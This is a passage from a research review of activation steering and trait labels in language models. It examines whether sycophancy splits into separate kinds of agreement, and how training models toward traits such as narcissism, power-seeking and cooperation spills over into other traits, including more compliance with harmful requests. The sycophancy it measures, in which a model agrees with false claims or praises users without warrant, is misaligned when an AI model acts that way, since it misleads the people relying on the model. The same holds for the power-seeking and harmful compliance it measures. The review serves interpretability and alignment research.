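The evidence that the two kinds of agreement steer separately is weaker than it looks in the table. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered models accepted every true claim and almost no false ones. Genuine agreement therefore could not rise and sycophantic agreement could hardly fall, so the researchers steered genuine agreement only down and sycophantic agreement only up.

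Suppose a model has just one general tendency to agree, and already accepts every true claim and rejects every false one. Strengthening that tendency would make it accept some false claims, and weakening it would make it reject some true ones. Each intervention would therefore appear to change only one kind of agreement.

The two directions are nearly orthogonal in the middle layers, but that doesn't require two kinds of agreement either. Let a be a direction for agreeing with the user and t a direction for giving a true answer. If the data contain equal numbers of responses that accept a true claim, accept a false one, reject a true one and reject a false one, then subtracting the mean of the other three groups gives

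sycophantic agreement = ⅔(a − t)
genuine agreement = ⅔(a + t)

If a and t are orthogonal and equally long, these two directions are also orthogonal and equally long. In early layers, where the model may not yet have computed whether the claim is true, t is close to zero and the two directions nearly coincide. This matches the geometry Vennemeyer and colleagues found.

It could also make steering selective without any ceiling. Adding a − t pushes the model to agree and to be wrong. Both pushes lead it to accept a false claim, but they work against each other when the claim is true. Subtracting a + t pushes it to disagree and to be wrong, which makes it reject true claims but has little net effect on false ones. The researchers still found selective effects after removing the other behaviours' directions before steering, but removing a + t would leave a − t unchanged.

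If the sycophantic-agreement direction includes a push toward false answers, selective steering would show that agreement and accuracy are separate factors, not that there are two kinds of agreement. Researchers could test for this push by steering along the direction when the user makes no claim and checking whether accuracy falls.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found limited overlap between a direction for abandoning correct answers under pressure and "truthful" directions from earlier work. This is some evidence against equating the two, though they studied different models and a different form of sycophancy.

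### Harder questions and longer conversations

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered Qwen3-30B on questions based on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, this time without the knowledge filter. Before steering, 49.8% of answers agreed with misinformation and 6.2% agreed with a true claim, so both scores had room to rise. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Direction and strength | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
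|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement, −32 | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Sycophantic agreement, +32 | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Genuine agreement, −32 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Genuine agreement, +32 | +0.9 | +2.9 |

The study reports selectivity of 4.5 for sycophantic agreement and 2.9 for genuine agreement. The side effects were all below one point, so the floor sets the denominator to 1 and these figures are just the largest target effects. Without the floor, the ratios would be 22.5 and 3.2. The absolute changes are more informative, and they are small. But the ceiling can't explain this pattern, so the pattern is better evidence of separate control than the larger effects on the controlled questions. A mixture of agreement and accuracy could still explain it.

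The researchers then tested steering in conversations where a user repeatedly pressed a false assumption. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement, a 13-fold difference. That ratio is large mainly because the second effect is close to zero. The effects on the number of times the model reversed its position were closer, at 0.14 and 0.10, a ratio of 1.4. Because every conversation involved a false assumption, the test couldn't show whether steering toward sycophantic agreement left genuine agreement unchanged.

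### Is genuine agreement part of sycophancy at all?

People don't call a model sycophantic for agreeing that 18 − 12 is 6. Separating sycophantic from genuine agreement therefore distinguishes sycophancy from a related behaviour rather than dividing it into parts. This is evidence of discriminant validity, which supports the label.

Steering a model away from sycophancy can also make it agree less with true statements. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) steered Llama-3-8B away from agreement and asked it about both sides of each topic, such as whether the Earth is flat and whether it is round. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 88.9% from a baseline of 93.2%. Agreement with well-established facts fell by 14.3% from a baseline of 95.7%.

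The activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in largely different subspaces, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. Buchan concludes that researchers may not be able to control a distinction they can read from activations. But Buchan built the direction by pooling both kinds of agreement, so it isn't surprising that it didn't separate them.

Praise is a better test of whether sycophancy itself has parts. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) cites an expert survey, *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026). The experts disagreed about many behaviours but were unusually consistent in recognising unwarranted praise as sycophantic. So if praise and sycophantic agreement steer separately, the split is between two kinds of sycophancy. Neither a single tendency to agree nor a mixture of agreement and accuracy can explain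 that split.

The measure of praise was narrow, though. The researchers made the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier scored the adjective as negative, neutral or positive. This shows whether steering changed how positive the adjective was, but not how often the model would praise someone without being prompted to.

The controlled questions were also unlikely to elicit praise. The follow-up study found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of those about chemistry. Praise and agreement may be more closely linked in conversations about values or personal decisions than in those about arithmetic.

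Parts of a trait that can change separately may still usually rise together. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures three facets of sycophancy, including excitement and obsequiousness, and all three were higher in models prompted to be highly sycophantic. The label may therefore still usefully describe a model's overall behaviour, even if it does not reliably predict which part an intervention will change.

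This could also explain how earlier studies steered "sycophancy" as a whole. A difference of means computed from a mix of flattering and overly agreeable answers will overlap with the directions for both.

### Splitting agreement further

Sycophantic agreement may itself have parts. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in to a false factual claim with adopting a user's opinion after starting from a neutral position. They built a direction for each behavior and tested each direction on both behaviors.

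The answer depended on the model, so a label may cover a mix of traits in one model and nearly a single trait in another. In Gemma-3-12B, the directions for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine of 0.84, and each worked about equally well on either kind. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was −0.11. Steering with the matching direction changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22% and opinion sycophancy by 59%, while steering with the other direction changed them by 11% and 19%. The two kinds are therefore only partly separable in Llama, because the other direction still had half the effect on factual sycophancy and about a third of the effect on opinion sycophancy.

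Baez and colleagues also found that steering Llama with two separate directions reduced sycophancy further than steering with a combined one. With separate directions, the lowest rates were 9% for factual sycophancy and 7% for opinion sycophancy, compared with 11% and 14% with the combined direction. But separate directions let researchers adjust two strengths instead of one, so some improvement is likely even if the labels for the two parts aren't quite right.

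The data used to build directions can also create a distinction that the model doesn't normally use. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B system prompts for three personas, one who agrees out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. From layer 14 onward, a simple classifier told the personas apart perfectly from the activations, while a judge reading the answers was right only 57.8% of the time. But the activations also reflect the system prompt, so the classifier may have detected the instructions rather than three kinds of sycophancy.

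To check this, Jain and colleagues removed the persona prompts and used situations that put different kinds of pressure on the model. Classifiers still reached 96.7% accuracy, but they could have been detecting differences between the situations. More tellingly, removing the directions for any of the three modes caused less than 7% as much disruption as erasing the whole layer's activations. The researchers didn't try to steer the model from one mode to another, so they haven't shown that the modes can be controlled separately.

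### Checking that a direction exists

A direction can also look convincing because it fits chance patterns in a small sample. Aamir and Bin Adil (September 2026) found a clear case in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, challenged the answers and looked for a direction that predicted whether the models would give in. Challenges such as "Are you sure?" made the models replace a correct answer with a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, respectively.

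They scored each direction by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen conversation where the model gave in above one where it didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a pilot with 52 conversations, a difference of means scored 0.81 on the data used to build it, but only 0.53 on new questions. With 1,536 dimensions and so few examples, a difference of means can separate almost any two groups.

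Their validation protocol has four steps:

- Test the direction on questions that played no part in building it. Holding out single conversations isn't enough, because conversations about the same question share most of their text.
- Shuffle the labels within each question and repeat the analysis, to see how well meaningless labels score.
- Run the same procedure on a distinction that must be present, such as whether the user challenged the answer.
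- Set the passing score in advance. Theirs was 0.70, and the direction also had to score more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average.

With the full data, the best direction in Qwen scored 0.582, just above the shuffled-label threshold of 0.574. The best direction in Llama scored 0.548, below its threshold of 0.581. Qwen therefore had at most a weak signal, and Llama had none distinguishable from chance. The known distinction scored 1.000 in both models, so the procedure worked.

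This doesn't refute the division of sycophancy that Vennemeyer and colleagues reported. They used larger models and thousands of examples per dataset, tested steering on new questions, and read the activations after the model had answered. Aamir and Bin Adil read the activations just before the second answer, when they contain only information that might predict that answer. They did not test steering, because their protocol allowed causal experiments only if a direction passed.

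Passing wouldn't guarantee that steering works, either. In Gemma-3-4B, Genadi and colleagues could detect sycophancy in the residual stream with 99.6% accuracy. But steering the residual stream raised the model's accuracy after a challenge only from 42.6% to 46.9%, while steering selected attention heads raised it to 53.6%.

Researchers also need to check what the steering score measures. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that steering SmolLM3-3B on multiple-choice questions pushed it toward the same letter on every question, regardless of which option agreed with the user. The unsteered model was already close to the maximum sycophancy score, so pushing it toward either letter lowered the score. Someone who tested only one direction could have mistaken the drop for a reduction in sycophancy.

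### Doubt as a route to less sycophancy

A direction can also reduce sycophancy without being built from examples of it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took vectors for the roles of skeptic, devil's advocate and judge from the library behind *The Assistant Axis*. They compared these with a purpose-built sycophancy vector on philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion. On average, the role vectors had 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. Yet each role vector's absolute cosine similarity with the purpose-built vector was below 0.17.

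Skepticism may reduce sycophancy indirectly, by making a model examine claims more closely and so find more reasons to disagree. The results therefore don't establish that doubt is a part of sycophancy. Steering toward conformist roles such as peacekeeper didn't reliably increase sycophancy, so the results don't suggest a simple scale from scrutiny to sycophancy either.

The effect in Qwen may not be specific to doubt, because random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy. The role vectors' effects in Qwen were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma, where random vectors had very little effect. As with Yap's agentic directions, the small cosines don't rule out a shared mechanism.

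### Are superiority and relevance parts of jealousy?

The difference between a part and a cause also matters for jealousy. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) studied the jealousy people feel when someone outdoes them. They built directions for "superiority" (the other person did better) and "relevance" (the activity is central to one's identity). As a control, they built a third direction for whether a story took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday.

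Each direction came from up to 200 pairs of short stories that differed in only one of these respects. The researchers made the three directions orthogonal and steered eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as they rated from 1 to 5 how much jealousy a situation would provoke. Steering toward superiority or relevance raised the ratings and steering away lowered them, while the weekday direction had little effect.

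The weekday control is more useful than a random vector because the models clearly represent the distinction being steered. The control makes general damage an unlikely explanation. But days of the week are emotionally neutral, so it can't show whether any unpleasant change to the story would raise the ratings. A direction for sadness or bad luck would be a harder test.

Shou and Guan call superiority and relevance both "antecedents" and "constituent factors" of jealousy, but a cause of an emotion is different from a part of it. In their psychological account, both factors are causes, since another person's success triggers jealousy and the importance of the activity strengthens it. A single emotion can have two separate causes, and both of these can be present without jealousy, as when someone loses to a rival at the thing they care about most and feels only admiration. Better candidates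 for the parts of jealousy appear on the rating scale, which runs from longing through feelings of inferiority and injustice to hostility. If researchers could steer hostility and longing separately, that would be evidence that "jealousy" names a blend.

The steering results don't show that the two factors can be controlled separately either, because Shou and Guan report only how the jealousy ratings changed. Steering toward superiority might also have led the model to rate the activity as more important. Measuring all three judgements after each intervention would settle this. Steering toward jealousy directly would also help, because if superiority is only a cause of jealousy, a clean jealousy direction should raise the jealousy rating without raising the model's rating of the rival's superiority.

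## Does spillover follow the trait or the method used to change it?

Besides steering, developers can make a model more optimistic with a system prompt or by training it on optimistic answers. If optimism itself makes a model grade more leniently, leniency should rise with all three methods. If leniency rises only with steering, the cause is probably the steering direction or the damage that steering does to the model.

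Whether spillover recurs under a second method is not conclusive on its own. Spillover that isn't part of the trait can recur because both methods share a flaw, such as examples that all contain praise. Spillover can also fail to recur because the second method produced a different kind of optimism, such as cheerful wording with no change in the model's predictions. The test works best when the methods have little in common and change the trait by similar amounts. Two steering methods may be too similar to count as independent, but even they can disagree. Siu and colleagues found that PCA and CAA changed the same off-target score in opposite directions.

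### Twenty-four traits and four methods

June Hunter and colleagues ran a large version of this test in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. Their 24 traits include narcissism, neuroticism, sycophancy, cooperation, caring about animals and claiming to be sentient. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (the model before the training that makes it an assistant) and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, and tried to raise each trait in four ways:

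- a system prompt that asks for the trait
- eight worked examples of the trait, placed before the question
- supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights so that it imitates 50 answers showing the trait
- reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training favours those that a judge model scores highest for the trait

The base model has no system prompt, and Nemotron didn't get the worked examples, so there were 240 runs. Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of these that barely raised the target trait.

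The first two of these methods change the text that the model reads, and the other two change its weights. None of them adds a vector to the activations, so the results can't show how much spillover a particular steering direction causes, but the controls and the way of comparing methods also apply to steering. System prompts are closely related to steering, because most trait directions come from answers written under such prompts. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) computes the effect of a prompt as the difference between a model's activations with and without it. This difference can vary between tokens, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

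A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for each trait. Hunter and colleagues turned these scores, s, into a trait level, z:

z = (1/σ) × mean of log[(s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the transformed scores for that trait, taken over the original model and all the versions of it made with the same method. The spillover from trait A to trait B is then

S(A→B) = z for B after raising A − z for B before

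A spillover of 1 is a shift of one standard deviation. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 89 to 99 counts as 2.14 before division by σ, compared with 0.40 for a rise from 50 to 60.

In Hunter and colleagues' median run, the average off-target effect was 0.27 times the target effect. The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 when they looked at each method and type of model separately. The same calculation gives about two-thirds for the orthogonal directions that Bhandari and colleagues used to steer Llama. That doesn't necessarily mean steering causes more spillover than other methods, because Bhandari and colleagues used a different scale and measured only five related traits, while Hunter and colleagues' 24 traits include some as different as self-preservation and caring about aesthetics.

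### Agreement across methods and models

To see whether spillover recurs, Hunter and colleagues compared the spillover from fine-tuning with the spillover in other runs aimed at the same traits:

| Fine-tuning compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompts, same model | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning, same model | 0.42 |
| Worked examples, base Qwen | 0.67 |
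| Worked examples, assistant Qwen | 0.16 |

These results can be read the way Campbell and Fiske read their tables of traits and methods. If spillover follows the trait, narcissism should have similar side effects whether researchers produce it by prompting or by training. This is partly true, but the side effects of fine-tuning changed more when the method changed than when the model did. Spillover therefore depends on the method as well as the trait, much as classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty reflected who made them.

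The methods also differ in how independent they are. All three models imitated the same 50 answers for each trait, which helps explain the 0.71. The worked examples came from those answers too, which may help explain the 0.67. Reinforcement learning used the same questions and judge but gave the model no answers to imitate, and it agreed less with fine-tuning. Worked examples failed to raise the target trait in six of the 24 runs on the assistant version of Qwen, so the side effects in its other runs may often have been weak and noisy too, which could explain its very low figure.

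Campbell and Fiske would also ask whether narcissism's side effects under prompting resemble those of narcissism under fine-tuning more than they resemble those of other traits. The correlations above don't answer this, because each one pools all the pairs of traits. An invented example shows how pooling can mislead:

| Target trait and method | Change in care for the user | Change in certainty |
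|---|---|---|
| Narcissism, prompted | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| Narcissism, fine-tuned | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Neuroticism, prompted | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Neuroticism, fine-tuned | −1.1 | 0.4 |

The correlation between prompting and fine-tuning across these results is 0.97, largely because both methods reduce care by about 1 and raise certainty by about 0.5 whichever trait they target. Subtracting these averages leaves the effect specific to narcissism, which has opposite signs under the two methods for each trait.

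### Drift and training on nothing in particular

Hunter and colleagues call such a shared shift drift. To estimate how much drift contributes to the effect of trait A on trait B, they average the effects on B of training toward all the other traits:

drift onto B = mean of S(A′→B), over every A′ except A and B

This average contains no information about trait A, but it predicted fine-tuning spillover with a rank correlation of 0.58. System prompts, which do target trait A, predicted it equally well, though the system-prompt figure covers only two of the three models.

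They also fine-tuned three copies of each model on answers that they built like the trait data but designed to bring out "nothing in particular". Changes after this neutral training predicted fine-tuning spillover at 0.34. The two estimates point the same way for Qwen3.5-9B, but drift is much larger:

| Measured trait | Drift | Neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
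| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Suppose that training this model to be more orderly lowered its care for the user by 1.10. The strength of this as evidence that "orderly" covers coldness as well as tidiness would depend on the baseline. Training toward an average trait lowers care by 0.99, so only 0.11 of the fall would be specific to orderliness. Subtracting the effect of neutral training instead would leave 0.76.

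Which baseline to use depends on what causes the drift. Neutral training accounts for the effects of fine-tuning itself. Drift also includes any effects shared by training toward the other traits. Several of those traits, such as narcissism and spitefulness, could themselves reduce care for the user, so subtracting drift could remove part of a real effect. An effect that remains after both subtractions is the best evidence about a label. If an effect remains only when neutral training is subtracted, researchers should check which other traits produce it.

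In Qwen3.5-9B, most of the drift is back toward the base model. Across the 24 traits, the drift had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base and assistant versions, or 0.72 after correcting for regression to the mean. Fine-tuning on almost any trait may undo some of the training that made the model a helpful assistant. If so, a loss of care for the user shows that this earlier training was fragile, and has little to do with the label of the newly trained trait.

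This can't be the whole explanation, because models with no assistant training to undo also show a shared shift. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base toward 24 traits and measured how its activations changed on neutral prompts. A shared component accounted for about 52% of the length of each change, so two changes with nothing else in common would have a cosine of about 0.52², or 0.27. All 276 pairs had positive cosines, even those whose traits were opposites in behaviour.

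The training objective also affects drift. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used six different objectives to train models on the same harmless data, such as mathematics problems and legal questions, then tested the models for the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. With large amounts of training, three objectives, including ordinary supervised fine-tuning, clearly increased these traits. Two others caused no statistically significant change, including one that penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Since the data were the same for every objective, the data alone can't explain the drift.

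A better baseline is often a model trained in the same way on acceptable material. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and a Llama model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Comparing the resulting models with ones trained only on correct advice separates the effect of harmful content from that of further training. Harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, while correct advice had a far smaller effect.

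Kaplan also found that the result could depend on whether Qwen reasoned before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of the model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Hunter and colleagues tested the same Qwen model with reasoning off, so the spillover they found might look smaller with reasoning on.

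A steering direction made by subtracting the activations for one set of answers from those for another should cancel much of the shift that both sets share, while subtracting an untrained model's activations from a trained model's would include that shift. Steering still has something like drift, because some behaviours change easily whatever the target. In the steering experiments by Ong and colleagues, the measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size, while the steered behaviour alone explained only 5% to 15%. If steering toward "optimistic" makes a model wordier, researchers should check how much wordier it gets when they steer toward other traits before attributing the change to optimism.

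*Does Steering Break Your Model?* includes a direction built from randomly divided examples, much like one of Raj's controls. This is the steering equivalent of training that targets no particular trait. Any side effects it shares with the trait direction are unlikely to come from the trait.

### Side effects that run one way

If two labels share a component, changing either trait should affect the other. Hunter and colleagues tried to predict how changing trait A would affect trait B from how changing B affected A. Their predictions correlated with the results at 0.56 under reinforcement learning, but only 0.18 under fine-tuning. Whether side effects occur in both directions therefore depends partly on the method. This may be because reinforcement learning directly rewards behaviour that the judge scores highly, so if two scoring rubrics reward the same behaviour, training on either would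 raise scores on both.

Some of the one-way effects after fine-tuning were large. Training toward honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training toward narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Training toward spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training toward power-seeking raised spitefulness by 0.12. If "narcissism" and "honesty and humility" named opposite ends of one disposition, training toward either should have substantially changed the score for the other, unless that score was already close to a limit.

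Steering toward one behaviour can increase a second, even when steering toward the second decreases the first. Ong and colleagues found such opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Most of the opposite-sign pairs, including all 39 in that model, passed a stricter test of both effects together. A single shared component can't explain these pairs by itself, because it should move both scores in the same direction.

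One-way effects may depend on how close a behaviour's representation is to the model's final decision. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied this by removing parts of the activations instead of adding to them. They found a small subspace for each of several reasons to refuse a request, such as copyright or deception, removed one at a time, and measured how strongly the model still preferred refusing over complying. Removing the subspace for one reason often affected refusals for another reason about as much as refusals for its own, but removing the other reason's subspace could have little effect on refusals for the first.

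Effects tended to be strongest when the two subspaces overlapped and the one being removed was also close to the directions associated with the decision to refuse. Overlap is symmetric, but one subspace can be closer to those directions than the other, which could explain why removing one behaviour affects the other more than the reverse. If so, steering a trait can have many side effects because the trait acts on a decision that other traits also influence, and its label may still name a single disposition.

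### Can human psychology predict the spillover?

If traits are related in a model as they are in people, correlations between human traits should predict which traits change together. Hunter and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a summary of psychological findings and had it predict the effects of fine-tuning. For example, people who are honest and humble tend to be less narcissistic, so training toward one should reduce the other. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the actual spillover, and 0.41 for the trait pairs with the strongest evidence in humans.

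Claude did about as well without the findings from human psychology, reaching 0.34 to 0.35 when the researchers let it use any approach or just its intuition. The psychology-based method also gave the same prediction for the effect of A on B as for B on A, so it couldn't predict any of the one-way effects.

Psychology's predictions failed most clearly for cooperation. A cooperative model should be kinder, but training toward cooperation reduced agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each, and raised punitiveness by 0.62 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. Much of this apparent callousness may come from drift rather than cooperation, which would weaken the evidence that "cooperation" means something different in a model. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift raises compliance by 0.56 and lowers care by 0.99, although these figures aren't directly comparable with the cooperation results, which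 are averages over three models. As in Blas and colleagues' test of the Big Two, the models partly resemble people.

### Three factors behind nineteen traits

Perhaps the trait labels divide a model's behaviour in the wrong places. Hunter and colleagues looked for better divisions with factor analysis, the method behind the Big Five. In place of people, they used versions of a model made by prompting or training, 73 to 89 for each original model. They first subtracted each method's average spillover, so that drift shared by all of a method's runs couldn't create a factor.

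They analysed the 19 traits closest to ideas in human psychology and found three factors. A trait's loading shows how strongly it goes with a factor, from −1 to 1:

| Factor | Traits that load most strongly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), taking risks (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) |
| 2 | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), punitiveness (−0.68), caring about animals (0.59) |
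| 3 | Honesty and humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), following moral rules (0.75) |

The factors account for about half of the variance and were very similar in all three models. Their similarity was at least 0.92, where 1 means identical, while 95% of randomly shuffled data scored 0.58 or lower. Since the analysis had removed each method's average, this similarity is some of the best evidence in the study that spillover has a structure beyond drift.

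The factors are in one respect better candidates for dispositions than the original labels, because they are derived from what changed together, without assuming that each label names a separate disposition. If training toward narcissism, power-seeking or risk-taking produces much the same changes, one factor describes the model more simply than three labels. It also makes more sense to group cooperation with moral rules than with kindness, because a model that strictly keeps agreements could be both cooperative and punitive.

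But a factor may also reflect how the researchers produced and scored the answers. As with Yap's single agency axis, scores can move together because of what the scoring measures. It is odd to find sycophancy grouped with narcissism, since a sycophantic model flatters the user while a narcissistic one flatters itself. Both might involve confident exaggeration, so the first factor could partly be a writing style. Ong and colleagues found that the strongest pattern in their steering results was a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, which also sounds more like a style than a disposition.

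The agreement between the three models is also less independent than it looks, because they shared the same questions, training answers and judge. The number of factors depends on which runs the analysis includes. When Hunter and colleagues used only the fine-tuning runs that raised a trait, the data supported only one or two factors. Self-preservation and utilitarian ethics fitted none of the three factors well. In the earlier activation experiment, which used a different version of the traits, only one of six behavioural factors reappeared inside the model more clearly than chance would predict.

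The factors are therefore hypotheses to test with new interventions. Researchers could steer toward the first factor without using the original training answers and check whether narcissism, risk-taking and sycophancy all rise. They should also try to raise narcissism while keeping sycophancy fixed. If this is easy, the factor describes traits that often change together in these experiments, but each may still be a separate disposition.

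### Training answers that contain several traits

A model can only learn a trait from answers that also show other things. A narcissistic answer may be longer, more confident and less kind than an ordinary one, and a model that imitates it may pick up all of these. To reduce this problem, Hunter and colleagues filtered their material in five stages:

1. Check that the judge gives no score to answers that have nothing to do with a trait.
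2. Score every example answer for all the other traits.
3. Remove questions whose high-trait and low-trait answers differ too much on more than one unintended trait.
4. Have a model rewrite the removed questions, and keep the version with the least spillover.
5. Write new questions to replace any that are still missing.

A question can still pass the filter if its answers differ on just one unintended trait. For example, if many narcissistic answers are also unkind, the filter could leave that link in place. The filter can also remove too much and hide a real effect, as matching optimistic and pessimistic answers for leniency would.

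Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their material never brings out one trait cleanly, so they can't tell how much spillover comes from the example answers and how much from the model. The second-stage scores could help separate the two. If fine-tuning raises exactly the traits the example answers already contain, the answers are the likely cause. Spillover that also appears under reinforcement learning is harder to attribute to the answers.

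Answers meant to show no trait can still carry the traits of the model that wrote them. In another early experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers that three other models had written without special instructions. Llama's traits moved toward those of the model whose answers it was trained on, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini, though the correlation for Nemotron was no better than chance. Researchers who use one model to write all their examples may therefore mistake that model's personality for spillover between traits. Using several models to write the examples would help separate the two.

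### Directions built from actions or from reasons

The material used to build a steering direction also matters. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two directions, both called "Behavioral Mode Axes", for each of 20 patterns of behaviour, including being organised, taking financial risks and yielding to pressure. The paper used everyday situations with two sensible courses of action. One direction came from short statements of what someone does, and the other from statements of why that choice appeals to them. The two directions for a pattern had an average cosine of only 0.37, even though they shared a label and came from the same situations.

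In one test, Llama-3.1-8B was asked what to do with six bags of mixed groceries. Without steering, it chose to organise them. Steering it away from organisation made it leave them in the bags, whether the direction used was built from reasons or from actions. Its explanation with the first direction was that this felt flexible and spontaneous, while with the second it was that it wasn't in the mood to unpack and didn't think it mattered. Counting only the choices would give the same target effect for both directions.

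The model makes the intended choice while expressing an unintended disposition, in this case apathy. Liu and colleagues call this mismatch "trait drift", which differs from the drift described above. The direction built from reasons reduced organisation without producing apathy, so apathy probably isn't essential to being disorganised, and the direction built from actions probably combines the two.

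The comparison doesn't show that answers are always poor material. Liu and colleagues deliberately left reasons out of the action statements, so the model had to supply its own, but ordinary answers often include reasons. The test options also came with reasons, so a steered model may have partly repeated those reasons.

Steering a model toward different dispositions can also lead it to the same choice. Liu and colleagues steered with one pattern's direction and tested choices that belonged to another. On average, a pattern's own direction changed the share of choices matching that pattern by 77.9 percentage points from one end of the steering range to the other. The researchers estimated that a direction with no overlap with the pattern's own would still change the share by 36.0 points. Random directions of the same length changed it by 9.1 points, so general damage from steering explains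 little of this spillover.

The model's explanations suggest another cause of spillover. Steering toward sensation-seeking made the model leave its recipes scattered, as steering away from organisation did, but the reason it gave was that hunting for them was exciting. Its organisation score changed even though it was expressing a love of excitement. Asking for reasons helps detect such cases, though a model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice.

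### Splitting a vector into parts

Instead of trying to collect perfectly clean examples, researchers can build a mixed vector and then take it apart. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, do this in four steps:

1. They collect activations from two sets of texts, one with the target property and one without.
2. They match each activation from the first set with its nearest neighbour in the second and subtract, which gives many small steering vectors instead of one average.
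3. They train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences. It learns 16 directions and rebuilds each difference from about four of them.
4. They steer with each direction, have a judge model describe what changes, and keep those with clear and distinct effects.

To measure purity, they steer a model as it answers 128 unrelated instructions. For each answer, a judge names the main concept that steering introduced, and another model turns that name into a vector, e. The score is the average similarity between these vectors:

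purity = mean of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), over all pairs of different instructions i and j

A direction that always introduces the same concept scores close to 1, while one that introduces disease in one answer and traffic in the next scores much lower.

Hiramatsu and colleagues tested the method on biomedical and unsafe text, using two layers in each of two models. In seven of the eight cases, the parts had a higher average purity than the whole vector. For unsafe text in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the whole vector scored 0.193 and its parts averaged 0.551. Some parts of the "unsafe" vectors made the model treat requests as illegal or avoid giving details, which is close to the opposite of what the label suggests. In some cases, removing such a part changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction, so the parts can be both easy to describe and able to affect behaviour.

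The exception, in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, shows that a fairly pure vector can still have a label that is far too broad. The whole "unsafe" vector had a purity of 0.504 there, higher than the average of its parts, because it mainly introduced cyberattacks.

The parts also aren't unique, because they depend on the sample of texts, the autoencoder's random starting point and the number of directions it can learn. Allowing more directions produced finer parts, so counting the parts doesn't show how many factors a label names. Singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical method, split the same differences into different parts with similar purity. Selecting parts with clear effects also raises the scores, though Hiramatsu and colleagues found that selection explained only some of the improvement.

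These results don't yet show how a personality trait would divide, because the method has been demonstrated only on topics and unsafe text. It might split an "optimistic" vector into one part that makes a model expect good outcomes and another that makes it praise people's work. This would show that the vector is mixed. To find out whether optimism is mixed too, researchers would still have to decide whether the label's meaning includes praise, and check whether prompts and training can also produce either effect without the other.
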